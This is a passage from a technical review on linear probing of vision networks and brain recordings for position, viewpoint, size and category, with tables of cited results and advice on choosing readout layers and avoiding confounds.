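The variance due to category is 4, so invariance to viewpoint is 1 − s² / (4 + s²). The last two columns of the table show how far the closest images lie from the threshold of the best linear readout whose weight vector has length 1.

| Viewpoint shift | Factorization | Invariance | Category margin | Viewpoint margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, at 90° to the category axis | 1 | 0.31 | 2 | 3 |
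| 3, at 45° | 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| 3, along the axis | 0 | 0.31 | not separable | 1 |
| 0.3, along the axis | 0 | 0.98 | 1.7 | not separable |

In the top three rows, viewpoint changes the activations by the same amount, so they are equally invariant. They differ only in the direction of the change, which determines whether a probe can read category. In the third row, the first activation is 5 for a car from the front, −1 for a car from the side, 1 for a chair from the front and −5 for a chair from the side. No threshold puts both cars on one side and both chairs on the other. In the bottom row, the shift is too small to mix up cars and chairs, but it is also too small for any threshold to separate front views from side views.

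The 45-degree row shows that both properties can be decoded without complete factorization. A probe can subtract the second activation from the first to cancel the viewpoint shift, but this leaves a margin of 2 sin θ instead of 2, so noise causes more errors. Lindsey and Issa simulated this with ten binary features, two of which lay along directions that weren't at right angles. With noisy data and few training examples, the probes became less accurate as the two directions moved closer together. A study with plenty of training images and little noise could therefore find excellent decoding from a layer with only moderate factorization.

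Lindsey and Issa then applied the measures to recordings from monkeys that had viewed 64 objects, with 128 recording sites in each of V4 and IT. The factorization of identity and of position increased from V4 to IT, and so did invariance. High-dimensional activity tends to look factorized by chance, because a random direction has an expected factorization of 1 − k/d if the other properties occupy k of d dimensions. They therefore shuffled the object labels for comparison, and factorization in both areas was higher in the original data than in the shuffled data.

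To test whether factorization matters for recognition, they altered the recordings on a computer. They shifted the average response to each object so that the differences between objects lay along the directions in which responses to a single object varied most. The amount of variation within and between objects stayed the same, but object decoding became much less accurate in both V4 and IT, so the neurons' partial invariance alone didn't explain how well a probe could identify objects. But this manipulation is extreme, and it doesn't measure how much the natural difference in factorization between the two areas contributes.

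Lindsey and Issa made 4,000 images from 100 scenes by separately varying each scene's background, lighting, object pose and camera viewpoint in ten ways. They tested trained networks, most of them ResNet-50s, and compared the last layer before the output with that of a ResNet-50 with random weights. Factorization was consistently higher in the trained networks for all four properties. Invariance was typically higher for background and lighting, but lower for object pose and camera viewpoint.

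The decrease in invariance to pose is the opposite of what the invariance hypothesis predicts. It can happen even if the activations change with pose exactly as much as before, because invariance here is one minus pose's share of the total variance. Suppose that background and lighting each cause a variance of 4 in the random network, and that pose and camera viewpoint each cause a variance of 1. Pose then accounts for 10% of the total, so the invariance to pose is 0.9. If training reduces the variances for background and lighting to 1 and leaves the other two unchanged, pose's share rises to 25% and the invariance falls to 0.75. The result therefore shows that training removes variation due to pose less than other variation. This may be why it seems to conflict with Biscione and Bowers, whose index compares the same object in two places with different objects and increases greatly after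 training.

Lindsey and Issa's "object pose" combines rotation of up to 90 degrees about each of three axes with changes in position and size. Their "camera viewpoint" is a random crop of the picture, which moves and enlarges the object but doesn't show a new side of it. An increase in the factorization of either property could therefore come mostly from position. The collection also includes networks trained without labels, so the increase isn't specific to training on categories.

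Networks with more factorized representations also tended to predict brain responses and behaviour better, across 12 datasets from monkeys and humans. This held when Lindsey and Issa compared only ResNet-50s. Invariance to background and lighting also correlated with better predictions, but invariance to pose and camera viewpoint did not. These are correlations across existing networks. Lindsey and Issa suggest training networks directly for factorization to test whether it causes the better predictions.

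### Why the studies disagree

Most of the apparent conflicts disappear once the images, the layer, the form of the readout and the measure are set side by side.

| Study | Images | What the researchers read | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | objects on photographs | monkey V4 and IT | linear decoding | position, size and pose better in IT |
| Hong and colleagues | stripes on grey | monkey V4 and IT | linear decoding | no advantage for IT |
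| Hong and colleagues | objects on photographs | top hidden layer of an earlier network | linear decoding | position improves during category training |
| *Limits to visual representational correspondence* | pictures of real objects | human brain scans | coding strength | features other than identity weaken along the pathway |
| Xie and colleagues | objects in rendered scenes | grids in the middle of ResNet-18 | linear decoding | position better after training with varied positions |
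| Xie and colleagues | objects in rendered scenes | pooled activations and class scores | linear decoding | position worse after category training with varied positions |
| Mahendran and colleagues | photographs | one number per channel, ResNet-50 | error of a nonlinear readout | viewpoint worse at layer4 than at layer3 |
| Lindsey and Issa | scenes with one property changed | last layer before the output | share and direction of variance | larger share for pose than with random weights, and less overlap |

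The two results from Xie and colleagues are the most useful for locating the decline, because both come from the same networks, images and type of probe. The decline must occur between the intermediate grids and the pooled activations, where the network removes the grid and the class readout begins. Hong and colleagues found no decline at the top hidden layer of their network. The two studies are consistent if that layer kept more spatial detail than a ResNet's pooled activations do.

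It is still unclear whether category training removes viewpoint. The larger errors at layer4 look like the start of invariance, but Mahendran and colleagues did not give their readouts the grid or test a network with random weights. A linear probe on the full grids of trained and untrained ResNet-50s could answer the question.

The training task affects how well position can be decoded even after pooling. Kutluozen and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of DINOv3, the transformer trained without labels, on rendered scenes from two artificial worlds. They summarized each image by averaging its patch vectors or by using a separate summary vector computed by the network. Probes on the trained network's summary vector predicted object positions with a mean R² of 0.88 and a minimum of 0.76, whereas the untrained network reached at most 0.31 for the positions of animals. Averaging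 the patches instead raised R² from 0.87 to 0.91 for the small animals but lowered it from 0.89 to 0.77 for large objects. A summary without a grid can therefore preserve position well, and training can greatly improve how well it does so, at least when the training doesn't reward the network for giving the same answer to every object in a category.

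## Choosing the layer to read from

Xie and colleagues found that training a ResNet-18 to categorize objects that appeared all over the frame made position easier to decode from its middle layers and harder to decode from its pooled activations. Anyone decoding a property from a ResNet therefore has to choose which layer to read. The usual default, the pooled vector that feeds the class scores, suits category but often not other properties. Besides the depth, they have to specify which values the probe receives and in what form, because a name like "layer3" doesn't settle either.

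### Readout points in a residual block

A block in layer3 of ResNet-50, other than the first, offers at least five places to attach a probe.

| Readout point | Grid and channels | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| First 1 by 1 convolution | 14 × 14 × 256 | a reduced mixture of the input channels |
| 3 by 3 convolution | 14 × 14 × 256 | the same, mixed across neighbouring locations |
| Last 1 by 1 convolution, after batch normalization | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | the correction r(x) |
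| Sum | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | x + r(x), with some negative values |
| Sum after ReLU | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | the input to the next block |

The first three omit whatever the shortcut carries past the convolutions, which can reverse a conclusion. Suppose one channel of x encodes an object's horizontal coordinate. If the block leaves that channel unchanged, r(x) is zero there, so a probe on r(x) finds no position even though the sum x + r(x) still contains it. If the block erases the channel, r(x) equals −x there, so a probe on r(x) reads the coordinate perfectly even though the block has removed it from the sum.

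Reading before or after the ReLU makes a smaller difference. The ReLU removes negative values, so a probe on the sum before it can read distinctions that no later layer receives. The sum after the ReLU is therefore the right place to measure what is available to the rest of the network.

Published studies read from different points. Alain and Bengio used the sixteen sums. *Head2Toe* (Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2022) used 52 points in a ResNet-50 whose blocks begin with normalization and ReLU. It took three from each block, two of them inside r(x), and added the output of the first max pooling, the last feature map, the pooled vector and the class scores. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) divided a ResNet into eight layers, with the last feature map as the seventh and its average as the eighth. The paper calls this average "the last layer", a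 term that can mean the class scores elsewhere.

### From a feature map to probe inputs

The number of weights in a probe depends on the readout point, the format and the number of answers.

| Activations | Weights for 1,000 classes | Weights for one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| layer1, whole grid | 802,816,000 | 802,816 |
| layer1, channel means | 256,000 | 256 |
| Final pooled vector | 2,048,000 | 2,048 |

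Pooling shrinks the 1,000-class probe on layer1 by a factor of 3,136, the number of grid locations. Alain and Bengio also suggest reducing the inputs by using a fixed random subset of the activations or by learning a projection to fewer dimensions. They warn that the projection matrix may need more storage than the probe.

Each format treats position differently. The next table compares them on the output of layer3.

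| Format | Inputs | What remains of an object's position |
|---|---|---|
| Whole grid, flattened | 200,704 | everything the grid contains |
| Global average pooling | 1,024 | traces left by borders and stride |
| Averages over a 2 by 2 division | 4,096 | how the response divides among the quarters |
| Random 1% of activations | 2,007 | samples from about two locations per channel |
| First 500 principal components | 500 | position, if it causes enough of the variance |
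| One grid location | 1,024 | what the surrounding patch reveals |

Coarse pooling is often a good compromise. In the invented image set, objects are centred 48, 112 or 176 pixels from the left of a 224-pixel frame. If an object is less than 96 pixels wide and a channel responds only to that object, the response ideally falls entirely in the left half, equally in both halves, or entirely in the right half. The same holds vertically, so four averages per channel, one per quadrant, distinguish all nine positions. They would not distinguish a small object centred 30 pixels from the left from one centred 60 pixels from the left, because both lie entirely in the left half.

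Principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most, so keeping only the first few can discard a property that a probe could have decoded. Suppose lighting causes a variance of 100 along one direction and viewpoint causes a variance of 1 along another, with no noise. Keeping only the first component discards viewpoint, even though it was perfectly decodable from the full activations. The components should also be computed from the training images alone.

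Reading from one or a few locations makes sense when the object's position is known. When Du and colleagues matched brain recordings to photographs, they could rely on the photographed objects being centred. In an early layer of one large vision transformer, averaging over only the central quarter of the picture, rather than all of it, raised accuracy by 15.6 points. The advantage disappeared in the deepest layers, where information about the object had spread to all locations. In images with objects all over the frame, reading only the centre would miss many of them.

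With few images, the whole grid is less expensive than the number of weights suggests. The ridge regression weights given earlier can also be written

w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹ y,

which is exactly the same solution. The matrix to invert now has one row per image instead of one per activation. With 778 training images it is 778 by 778, whether each image supplies 256 numbers or 802,816. Overfitting remains a danger, so λ still needs careful tuning. But a study of a few thousand rendered images has little computational reason to discard the grid before looking for position in it.

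Differences in feature format can easily be mistaken for effects of depth. If a researcher flattens layer2 and average-pools layer4, a drop in position accuracy between them could come entirely from the averaging. The comparison is fair only if both layers keep their spatial grid, preferably with the same number of locations, or if both are pooled. A probe applied to the grid can also be equivalent to one on the pooled vector, as the earlier identity for 1 by 1 convolutions showed.

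### A selection procedure

Suppose the aim is to read azimuth from a frozen ResNet-50 for cars that were not used to fit the probe. The invented set has only three cars, so there is only one each for fitting the probe, choosing the layer and testing. A larger set of 60 aligned car models, each rendered from many directions, would allow the following procedure.

1. Fix the property, its numerical form and the kind of generalization. Here the probe predicts the sine and cosine of azimuth and must work on unfamiliar cars.
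2. List the candidate readout points and formats before seeing any scores, for example the outputs of all sixteen blocks after the ReLU, each averaged over a 2 by 2 division of its grid as nearly as its size allows.
3. Split by car. Assign 40 models to training, 10 to validation and 10 to testing, with all images of a model in the same group.
4. At each layer, rescale the activations using the training images, fit probes with a range of penalties λ, and keep the λ with the lowest validation error.
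5. Choose the layer with the lowest validation error.
6. Run the chosen probe on the test cars and report that score. Report the test scores of the other fifteen layers as well, each with its own λ from step 4, and mark the layer chosen in step 5.

The main result is the test score of the layer chosen on validation data, even if another layer scores higher on the test set. The test scores for all layers are also worth reporting because they show whether the choice of layer matters. A flat curve means that many layers would do, while a sharp peak suggests either a real difference between layers or a noisy measurement. An untrained network and any control task should go through the same steps, with λ chosen separately for each.

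The validation set has to differ from the training set in the same way the test set does. If the test set contains new cars but the validation set contains only new pictures of the training cars, validation will favour layers that encode each car's views separately, and these layers may fail on the test cars.

*Consistency of Scale Equivariance in Internal Representations of CNNs* (2020) shows how much the penalty can depend on this. Andrearczyk, Graziani and colleagues used the channel means of a late layer of InceptionV3, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet, to predict how large an object appears. They fitted the probes to photographs of albatrosses, with and without a lasso penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero.

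| Test photographs | R² without penalty | R² with lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Other albatrosses | 0.843 | 0.839 |
| Kites (the birds) | 0.672 | 0.745 |
| Racing cars | 0.086 | 0.560 |

Only the lasso probe works reasonably well on cars, although it does no better than the other probes when validated on albatrosses. It used 40 of the 1,280 channels, so a small set of channels encodes size in a way that carries over between very different objects.

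### The best of sixteen layers

Choosing the layer on the test data inflates the reported score. Suppose all sixteen blocks of a ResNet-50 allow a probe exactly 70% accuracy in the long run. On a test set of 100 images, chance alone gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. The largest of sixteen independent, normally distributed values lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The best layer would therefore score about 78%, eight points more than any layer deserves. A paper that compared this layer with the pooled vector would report a clear advantage for intermediate layers where none exists.

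In practice the layers are tested on the same images, and an image that is hard to decode at one layer is often hard at the next. If the errors in any two layers' scores have correlation ρ, the shared part of the error raises or lowers all the scores together, and the average inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

| Test images | Average best score, ρ = 0 | Average best score, ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
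| 100 | 78.1% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| 10,000 | 70.8% | 70.4% |

Choosing the layer on 100 validation images and testing it on 100 others removes the inflation. The chosen layer's validation score still averages about 78% when the errors are independent, but its test score averages 70%. If there are too few images for three groups, a researcher can repeat the whole procedure with a different test group, choosing the layer from the remaining images each time. The average test score then describes the procedure as a whole, even if the chosen layer differs between repetitions.

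### Object size

Object size is a clear example of a property that is easiest to decode before the end of the network. In *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs*, Graziani, Lompech and colleagues (2021) defined size as the share of the image's area inside the object's bounding box. They fitted linear regressions to predict size from the channel means at successive layers of InceptionV3 and ResNet-50. They used 70% of 441 albatross photographs for fitting and the rest for testing.

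In InceptionV3, R² for predicting size from the channel means was below zero in the first three blocks tested, rose to 0.84 in the ninth, and fell to 0.54 in the eleventh and last. It was −0.12 for the class scores before softmax. ResNet-50 gave a similar curve. With random weights, R² in InceptionV3 never exceeded 0.08, so training on categories had made size much easier to read from the channel means, although ImageNet labels don't include size. Results were similar for racing cars and kites.

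Global average pooling removes less information about size than about position. If a channel is 1 wherever there is an albatross and 0 elsewhere, its mean is the share of the grid that the bird covers. Andrearczyk and colleagues point out that a probe could read size this way, but note that this can't explain why a probe fitted to birds works on cars, which activate different channels. Some channels apparently respond to size itself. The probe may also be using features common to close-ups of any subject, which tend to have a blurred background and little sky.

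The size of the input image can also distort the measurement. Graziani and colleagues gave InceptionV3 random-noise images of various sizes. A regression on the channel means of an early block, trained on five images, predicted image width almost perfectly. The prediction failed when they averaged only the locations whose patches lay entirely inside the image. The information came from the zero padding at the border, which makes up a larger share of a small grid. A study of object size should therefore keep all inputs the same size, as Graziani and colleagues did for the albatrosses.

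They then used the curves to shorten both networks for a medical task, predicting the average area of cell nuclei in images of breast tissue. A network that ignores size is at a disadvantage in this task. For ResNet-50, they removed the last block of layer4 and averaged the output of the block before it.

| ResNet-50 | Average error in nucleus area (pixels) | Agreement on magnification (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
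| Trained from random weights | 95.66 | 0.461 |
| Pretrained, all 16 blocks | 70.08 | 0.610 |
| Pretrained, 15 blocks | 54.76 | 0.623 |

Both pretrained versions supply 2,048 channel means, so the number of inputs can't explain the lower error. The researchers chose where to cut the network using test scores on natural photographs, so the choice doesn't inflate the result on tissue. But the gain in identifying the magnification was small. The researchers also count the removed weights as a saving in training, which implies that the networks continued to learn on the tissue images. The result therefore concerns both a good starting point for further training and what a frozen layer encodes.

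### New conditions at test time

Even for decoding category, the pooled vector can be a poor choice when the test images differ from the training images. Uselis and Oh fitted linear probes to all layers of frozen networks, without pooling the intermediate grids. In one experiment, they trained the probes on the network's training images and used validation images from the new conditions only to choose the layer and settings.

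One test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The network has to recognize blond hair, but few of the blond people in the training images are men, so it can rely on cues to sex. The score is the lowest accuracy across groups. A new probe on the pooled vector of ResNet-50 scored 56.0%, and one on the best intermediate layer scored 82.0%. On Waterbirds, where the background usually indicates the type of bird during training, the scores were 79.4% and 87.1%.

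Some of these gains come from reading the features before pooling rather than from reading an earlier layer. On Waterbirds, the last feature map before pooling scored 86.7%, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement. No trained weights lie between this map and the pooled vector, and any probe on the vector is equivalent to some probe on the map, so format matters more here than depth. When the probes were trained on images with balanced groups, the two readouts scored 94.0% and 93.9%. The pooled vector therefore contained the information, but the original probe had learned weights that relied on the wrong cue. On CelebA, by contrast, the output of layer2 reached 80.6%, so reading earlier may itself help there.

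To check whether larger probe inputs explained their results, Uselis and Oh reduced every layer of a ResNet-18 to 512 principal components. The network had been trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They trained the probes on pictures with a distortion such as noise or blur, and tested them on other pictures with the same distortion.

| Readout from ResNet-18 | Inputs | Accuracy, all inputs (%) | Accuracy, 512 components (%) |
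|---|---|---|---|
| Output of layer2 | 8,192 | 74.3 | 71.4 |
| Output of layer3 | 4,096 | 75.3 | 74.6 |
| Output of layer4 | 2,048 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| Pooled vector | 512 | 69.9 | 69.9 |

With equal numbers of inputs, the output of layer3 still leads the pooled vector by nearly five points. On the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, however, the unpooled output of layer4 gave the best readout, with 45.0% against 42.7% for layer3. The best layer for one set of categories may therefore not be the best for another, even with the same architecture and distortions. On undistorted images, category accuracy generally rose with depth, as in Alain and Bengio's table.

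Uselis and Oh suggest that intermediate layers are less sensitive to the change in conditions. For each group of images, they divided the average squared distance between training and test images by the average squared distance among the training images. A ratio of 1 means that the test images are no farther from the training images than the training images are from one another. In CelebA, rare groups departed most from a ratio of 1 in the pooled vector. A network can fit its few training examples of blond men individually, which would separate them from new photographs of blond men.

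Their smallest gains deserve less confidence. Across four altered versions of ImageNet, the best intermediate layer beat the pooled vector by about 2 points on silhouettes and on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and by 0.91 and 0.34 points on the other two. The researchers chose these layers using the test images, so selection could have produced some of the advantage. Selection can't plausibly explain the 26-point gain on CelebA, where they chose the layer using separate images.

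### Features from several layers

A probe can read from several layers at once. Head2Toe, a method by Evci and colleagues, averages each layer's feature map over coarse patches, scales each layer's features to the same norm, and joins them into one list of up to 1.7 million numbers. It then trains a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature towards zero together. It ranks the features by the size of their weights, keeps a small fraction, and trains a new classifier on those. Cross-validation on the training images determines the fraction kept and the patch size.

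They tested it on 19 tasks with 1,000 training images each. Some of these tasks involve classifying position or viewpoint into one of several classes. The flat shapes in the table rotate only within the picture plane, while the toys are seen from different directions in three dimensions.

| Accuracy with ResNet-50 (%) | Chance | Final pooled vector | Features from all layers | Whole network retrained |
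|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of a flat shape | 6.3 | 40.4 | 64.9 | 94.8 |
| Orientation of a flat shape | 6.3 | 37.0 | 51.1 | 47.1 |
| Azimuth of a toy | 5.6 | 19.6 | 39.6 | 35.0 |
| Elevation of the camera above a toy | 11.1 | 25.5 | 43.1 | 33.3 |
| Breed of a cat or dog | 2.7 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 79.1 |

Reading from all layers doubles the accuracy for azimuth and hardly changes it for breed. This fits the view that the last layers of an ImageNet network preserve information about the trained categories better than information about viewpoint. However, Head2Toe also has access to a coarse grid and many more features, so we can't attribute the improvement to the extra layers alone. For location, cross-validation selected fine patches, with about 8,000 features per layer, which suggests that much of the gain came from the grid.

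The frozen ImageNet features still preserve location much less well than features learned by training on the location task itself. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights on the same 1,000 images located the shape with 87.9% accuracy.

A simpler experiment by Evci and colleagues separates the effect of depth from that of the number of features. They joined the pooled vector to about 2,048 features from one other layer, chosen for each task by its test score, and average accuracy rose by 3.5%. When they instead joined it to the pooled vector of a second ResNet-50, trained from different random weights, average accuracy came within 1% of that result. Much of the average gain therefore came from having more features, and choosing the layer on the test data could explain some of the remaining difference. The gain varied widely between tasks, as did the best layer. Intermediate layers helped most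 on tasks for which ImageNet features were least useful.

### Layers matched to the brain

Comparing a network with the brain also requires choosing a readout layer. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks by how well they predict recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. For each area, it selects the layer that best predicts a public set of recordings, then uses that layer to score the network on other recordings. The public recordings thus serve as validation data. The layer assigned to IT predicts IT neurons better than the other candidate layers do, but it isn't necessarily the best layer for reading category, position or viewpoint, since a layer can predict neurons well through whatever properties the two share.

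The choice of layer can have a large effect on decoding accuracy. Du and colleagues used recordings of electrical activity from the scalp to identify which of 200 pictures a person was viewing. With a ResNet-50 trained on captioned images, they succeeded 67.7% of the time using the third of its four stages and 40.3% using its final output. They ran this comparison on the test pictures and call it exploratory. Choosing the best of only four stages this way could inflate its accuracy by a few points at most, far less than the 27-point gap. But the final output passes through learned, attention-based pooling and the third stage's output does not, so part of the gap may come from the difference in pooling rather than depth.

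## From decodable to carried and used

The selection procedure ends with a layer and a test score. Suppose a probe on the output of layer3 predicts an object's horizontal position with an R² of 0.9 on new images. It is tempting to reason from there as follows:

1. A probe can read position from layer3.
2. So layer3 represents position.
3. So layer3 computed it.
4. So the network uses it to name the object.

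Each of these conclusions needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it. Untrained baselines and control tasks help establish that layer3 represents position, because they show how much of the score comes from the architecture or from the probe's ability to memorize. But the probe might still be reading another property correlated with position. Neither check shows which layer computed position or whether the network uses it.

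### Confounds

A confound is a second property that varies with the one of interest, so a probe can predict one by decoding the other. The invented image set prevents this with a crossed design, in which every category appears equally often at every position and from every viewpoint.

A hypothetical image set has equal numbers of cars and shoes, with 90% of the cars large in the frame and 90% of the shoes small. One layer has a single activation, +1 for large objects and −1 for small ones. Another layer has the same activation and a second one that averages +1 for cars and −1 for shoes, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. In a crossed version of the images, half the cars and half the shoes are large. The table gives the accuracy of the best category probe.

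| The layer encodes | Trained and tested on confounded images | Trained on confounded, tested on crossed | Trained and tested on crossed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Size and category | 93% | 72% | 84% |

The two layers score almost the same on the confounded images, although only one of them encodes category. Their scores differ clearly only when the probe is both trained and tested on crossed images. A probe trained on confounded images learns to rely partly on size, so its score of 72% on crossed images understates the category information in the second layer.

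Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurate a probe can be by relying on confounds in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses and buildings, they trained a probe on the first block of layer4, using 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it. They then collected 50 more photographs without the object that the probe wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe to tell these from other photographs without the object. The second probe never trained on a photograph labelled as containing the object. Yet the second probes detected the original objects with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The weight vectors of the two probes for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets.

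A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its direction in activation space matches the intended concept. It is less clear how much of the 74% comes from confounds, because a horse probe may wrongly accept a photograph of a cow, and having four legs and a long head is arguably part of looking like a horse.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran a more direct test by replacing the backgrounds of the test photographs with random ones. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%. Probes that used object outlines during training to learn which locations to respond to were less accurate on the original photographs, at 63%, but fell only to 59% on the altered ones. The ordinary probes had trained on natural backgrounds, so their 55% corresponds to the middle column of the table above. It shows what those probes relied on, and the layer may encode the objects better than this score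 suggests. The probes were also poorly constrained, with 100 training photographs, about 100,000 activations and no penalty on large weights.

The best way to address confounds is to train and test the decoder on crossed images. If position varies independently of category, size, viewpoint and background, a high position score has few other explanations. But a crossed design excludes only the confounds that the designer thought of and could vary. It works better for position than for category, because nobody can show cars without any of the parts that make them cars.

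### What a block adds to its input

Even if a probe cleanly decodes position from a block's output, the block may not have computed it. If r(x) = 0, the block passes on x unchanged, and a probe scores the same before and after it. The score at any depth also reflects what all earlier blocks computed.

In an extreme case, Alain and Bengio stacked 128 fully connected layers to classify handwritten digits and added one long shortcut around the first half. The shortcut made the network trainable, but probes inside the bypassed half showed that no useful signal was passing through it, although its weights weren't zero. Probes placed only after the shortcut would not have revealed this.

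Probing r(x) on its own, comparing scores before and after the block, and removing the block are three ways to find out what a block contributes, and they can give different results. In the table, s is an object's horizontal coordinate, x and r(x) have two channels each, and the last column shows what happens to a readout fitted to the intact output when it receives only x.

| The block | x | r(x) | Output | Probe on r(x) | Score before and after | Readout without the block |
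|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copies position | (s, 0) | (s, 0) | (2s, 0) | perfect | perfect, perfect | half the true value |
| moves position | (s, 0) | (−s, s) | (0, s) | perfect | perfect, perfect | always 0 |
| makes position readable | (0, 0) | (0, s) | (0, s) | perfect | chance, perfect | always 0 |

In the last row, x must encode position somewhere else in a form that a linear probe can't read, since a block can't create information about the image. A probe on r(x) gives the same result in all three cases. Comparing probe scores before and after each block identifies the one that makes position readable. Removing blocks shows that later layers depend on the second and third, though only the third made position easier to read.

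Real blocks mix these cases. Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, compared the features that channels respond to before and after each block. In some channels the input feature passed through, in others the block's feature replaced it, and many combined the two. Often the input channel responded to a small version of a feature and r(x) to a larger version, so their sum responded to both. The addition makes such a channel tolerant to size, and a researcher who examined only one term would miss this.

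"Before the block" also needs a definition at the start of a stage, because a trained convolution on the shortcut changes x there. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) treats the output of that convolution as the block's input. This isolates the effect of r(x) but leaves out whatever the shortcut computes.

Comparing scores can also make the last step of a longer computation look responsible for the whole gain. In the four-pixel example, the filter's sums are linear, so they can't make category easier for a linear probe to read. The whole gain therefore appears at the ReLU, even though a ReLU applied directly to the pixels would have changed nothing.

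Spiridonov and colleagues also used reconstructions to attribute losses of recoverable information to single convolutions. In ResNet-50, the 1 by 1 convolutions that increase the number of channels preserved nearly everything at every depth, with R² around 1. For those that reduce the number of channels, R² began at 0.84 and fell with depth. The best predictor of R² was how tightly a convolution compresses its input, measured as the number of principal components that hold 98% of the input's variance, divided by the number of output channels. Four convolutions of the same shape in layer2 had ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, with R² values of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, respectively.

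Replacing a convolution's trained weights with random ones changed R² by only 0.003 on average in ResNet-50, but the trained singular vectors and singular values had opposing effects. Giving the random weights the trained singular vectors, which set the directions the convolution responds to, raised R² by 0.035. Giving them the trained singular values, which set how strongly it responds to each direction, lowered R² by 0.021.

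A layer's score can also differ between two networks because its inputs differ. Spiridonov and colleagues recovered the input from the last layer of a ResNet-18 with an R² of 0.93 when the network was trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but only 0.49 when it was trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Averaged over layers, the difference between the two networks was 0.060 with trained weights in the measured layer and 0.057 with random weights, so it came almost entirely from the layers' inputs. Differences in position scores between two networks could have the same cause.

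### When a block can be undone

A block can destroy information if r(x) cancels part of x, but not if r changes more slowly than its input. The Lipschitz constant of r is the smallest number L such that

‖r(a) − r(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for all inputs a and b.

Suppose L is less than 1 and two inputs give the same output, so that a + r(a) = b + r(b). Then a − b = r(b) − r(a), so ‖a − b‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖, which is possible only if a = b. Different inputs therefore give different outputs.

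Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, used this condition to run residual networks backwards. To recover x from y = x + r(x), they start with the guess x₀ = y and repeat

xₖ₊₁ = y − r(xₖ).

With r(x) = 0.5x and y = 3, the guesses are 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on. The error halves each time, so the guesses approach the true value, 2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If r(x) = 2x, then L is 2, but dividing the output, 3x, by 3 still recovers x.

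Even if x can be recovered from a block's output, a probe may no longer be able to read position from it. With r(x) = −0.9x, the output is 0.1x, so a little added noise or a fixed penalty on the probe's weights could hide a property that was easy to read before. An invertible block can also change a linear code into one that only a nonlinear decoder can read.

The standard ResNet-50 departs from the theorem in two ways. It applies a ReLU after the addition, which can erase differences however small L is. It also downsamples. The first block of layer2, for example, turns 802,816 numbers into 401,408, and any continuous function that does this must give some different inputs the same output. This need not happen to any two real pictures, though, because each picture consists of only 150,528 numbers. Behrmann and colleagues avoided the downsampling problem by moving values from neighbouring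 locations into separate channels, which shrinks the grid without dropping any values.

They then compared networks with and without a limit on the Lipschitz constant of each layer.

| Limit on each layer | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-100 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.69 | 23.97 |
| 0.9 | 6.78 | 24.58 |
| 0.7 | 6.93 | 25.99 |
| 0.5 | 8.71 | 29.45 |

Guaranteeing that the network loses no information therefore reduces accuracy only slightly if the limit is loose. This agrees with the earlier i-RevNet result and is further evidence that a classifier doesn't have to discard position.

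Without the limit, Behrmann and colleagues could reconstruct the input of networks trained on MNIST but not of networks trained on either CIFAR collection. A failed reconstruction alone is weak evidence that a network isn't invertible, because the iteration can diverge even when a block is invertible, as it does for r(x) = 2x. For CIFAR-10, however, the networks' singular values also indicated that they weren't invertible. So the shortcut alone doesn't guarantee that position survives, and training on harder pictures seems to make information loss more likely.

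### Removing blocks and gradual refinement

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a ResNet with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10 and then deleted one block at a time, leaving its shortcut in place. Most deletions had no noticeable effect on classification error, though deleting a block that shrinks the grid raised it modestly. They found much the same in a 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. In a 15-layer VGG network, by contrast, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance.

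They explained this by counting paths. At every block, a signal can go through r or around it, so three blocks offer 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output. Deleting one block leaves four of them intact. A network without shortcuts has only one path, so deleting any block breaks it. The error was still only about 20% with ten of the 54 blocks deleted. Swapping blocks of the same size also raised the error smoothly instead of breaking the network.

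These results are a reason not to assume that each block performs an indispensable step. But Veit and colleagues measured only category accuracy. Deleting a block might leave category accuracy unchanged and still make position harder to decode, if the class scores don't depend on position or if other blocks supply similar features. A researcher testing a block's role in encoding position would have to delete it and measure position decoding in later layers, with both the original probe and a newly fitted one.

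Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, proposed that most blocks make small improvements to an existing answer. Let ℒ(x) be the classification loss as a function of the activations x. If the correction is small, then

ℒ(x + r(x)) ≈ ℒ(x) + r(x) · ∇ℒ(x),

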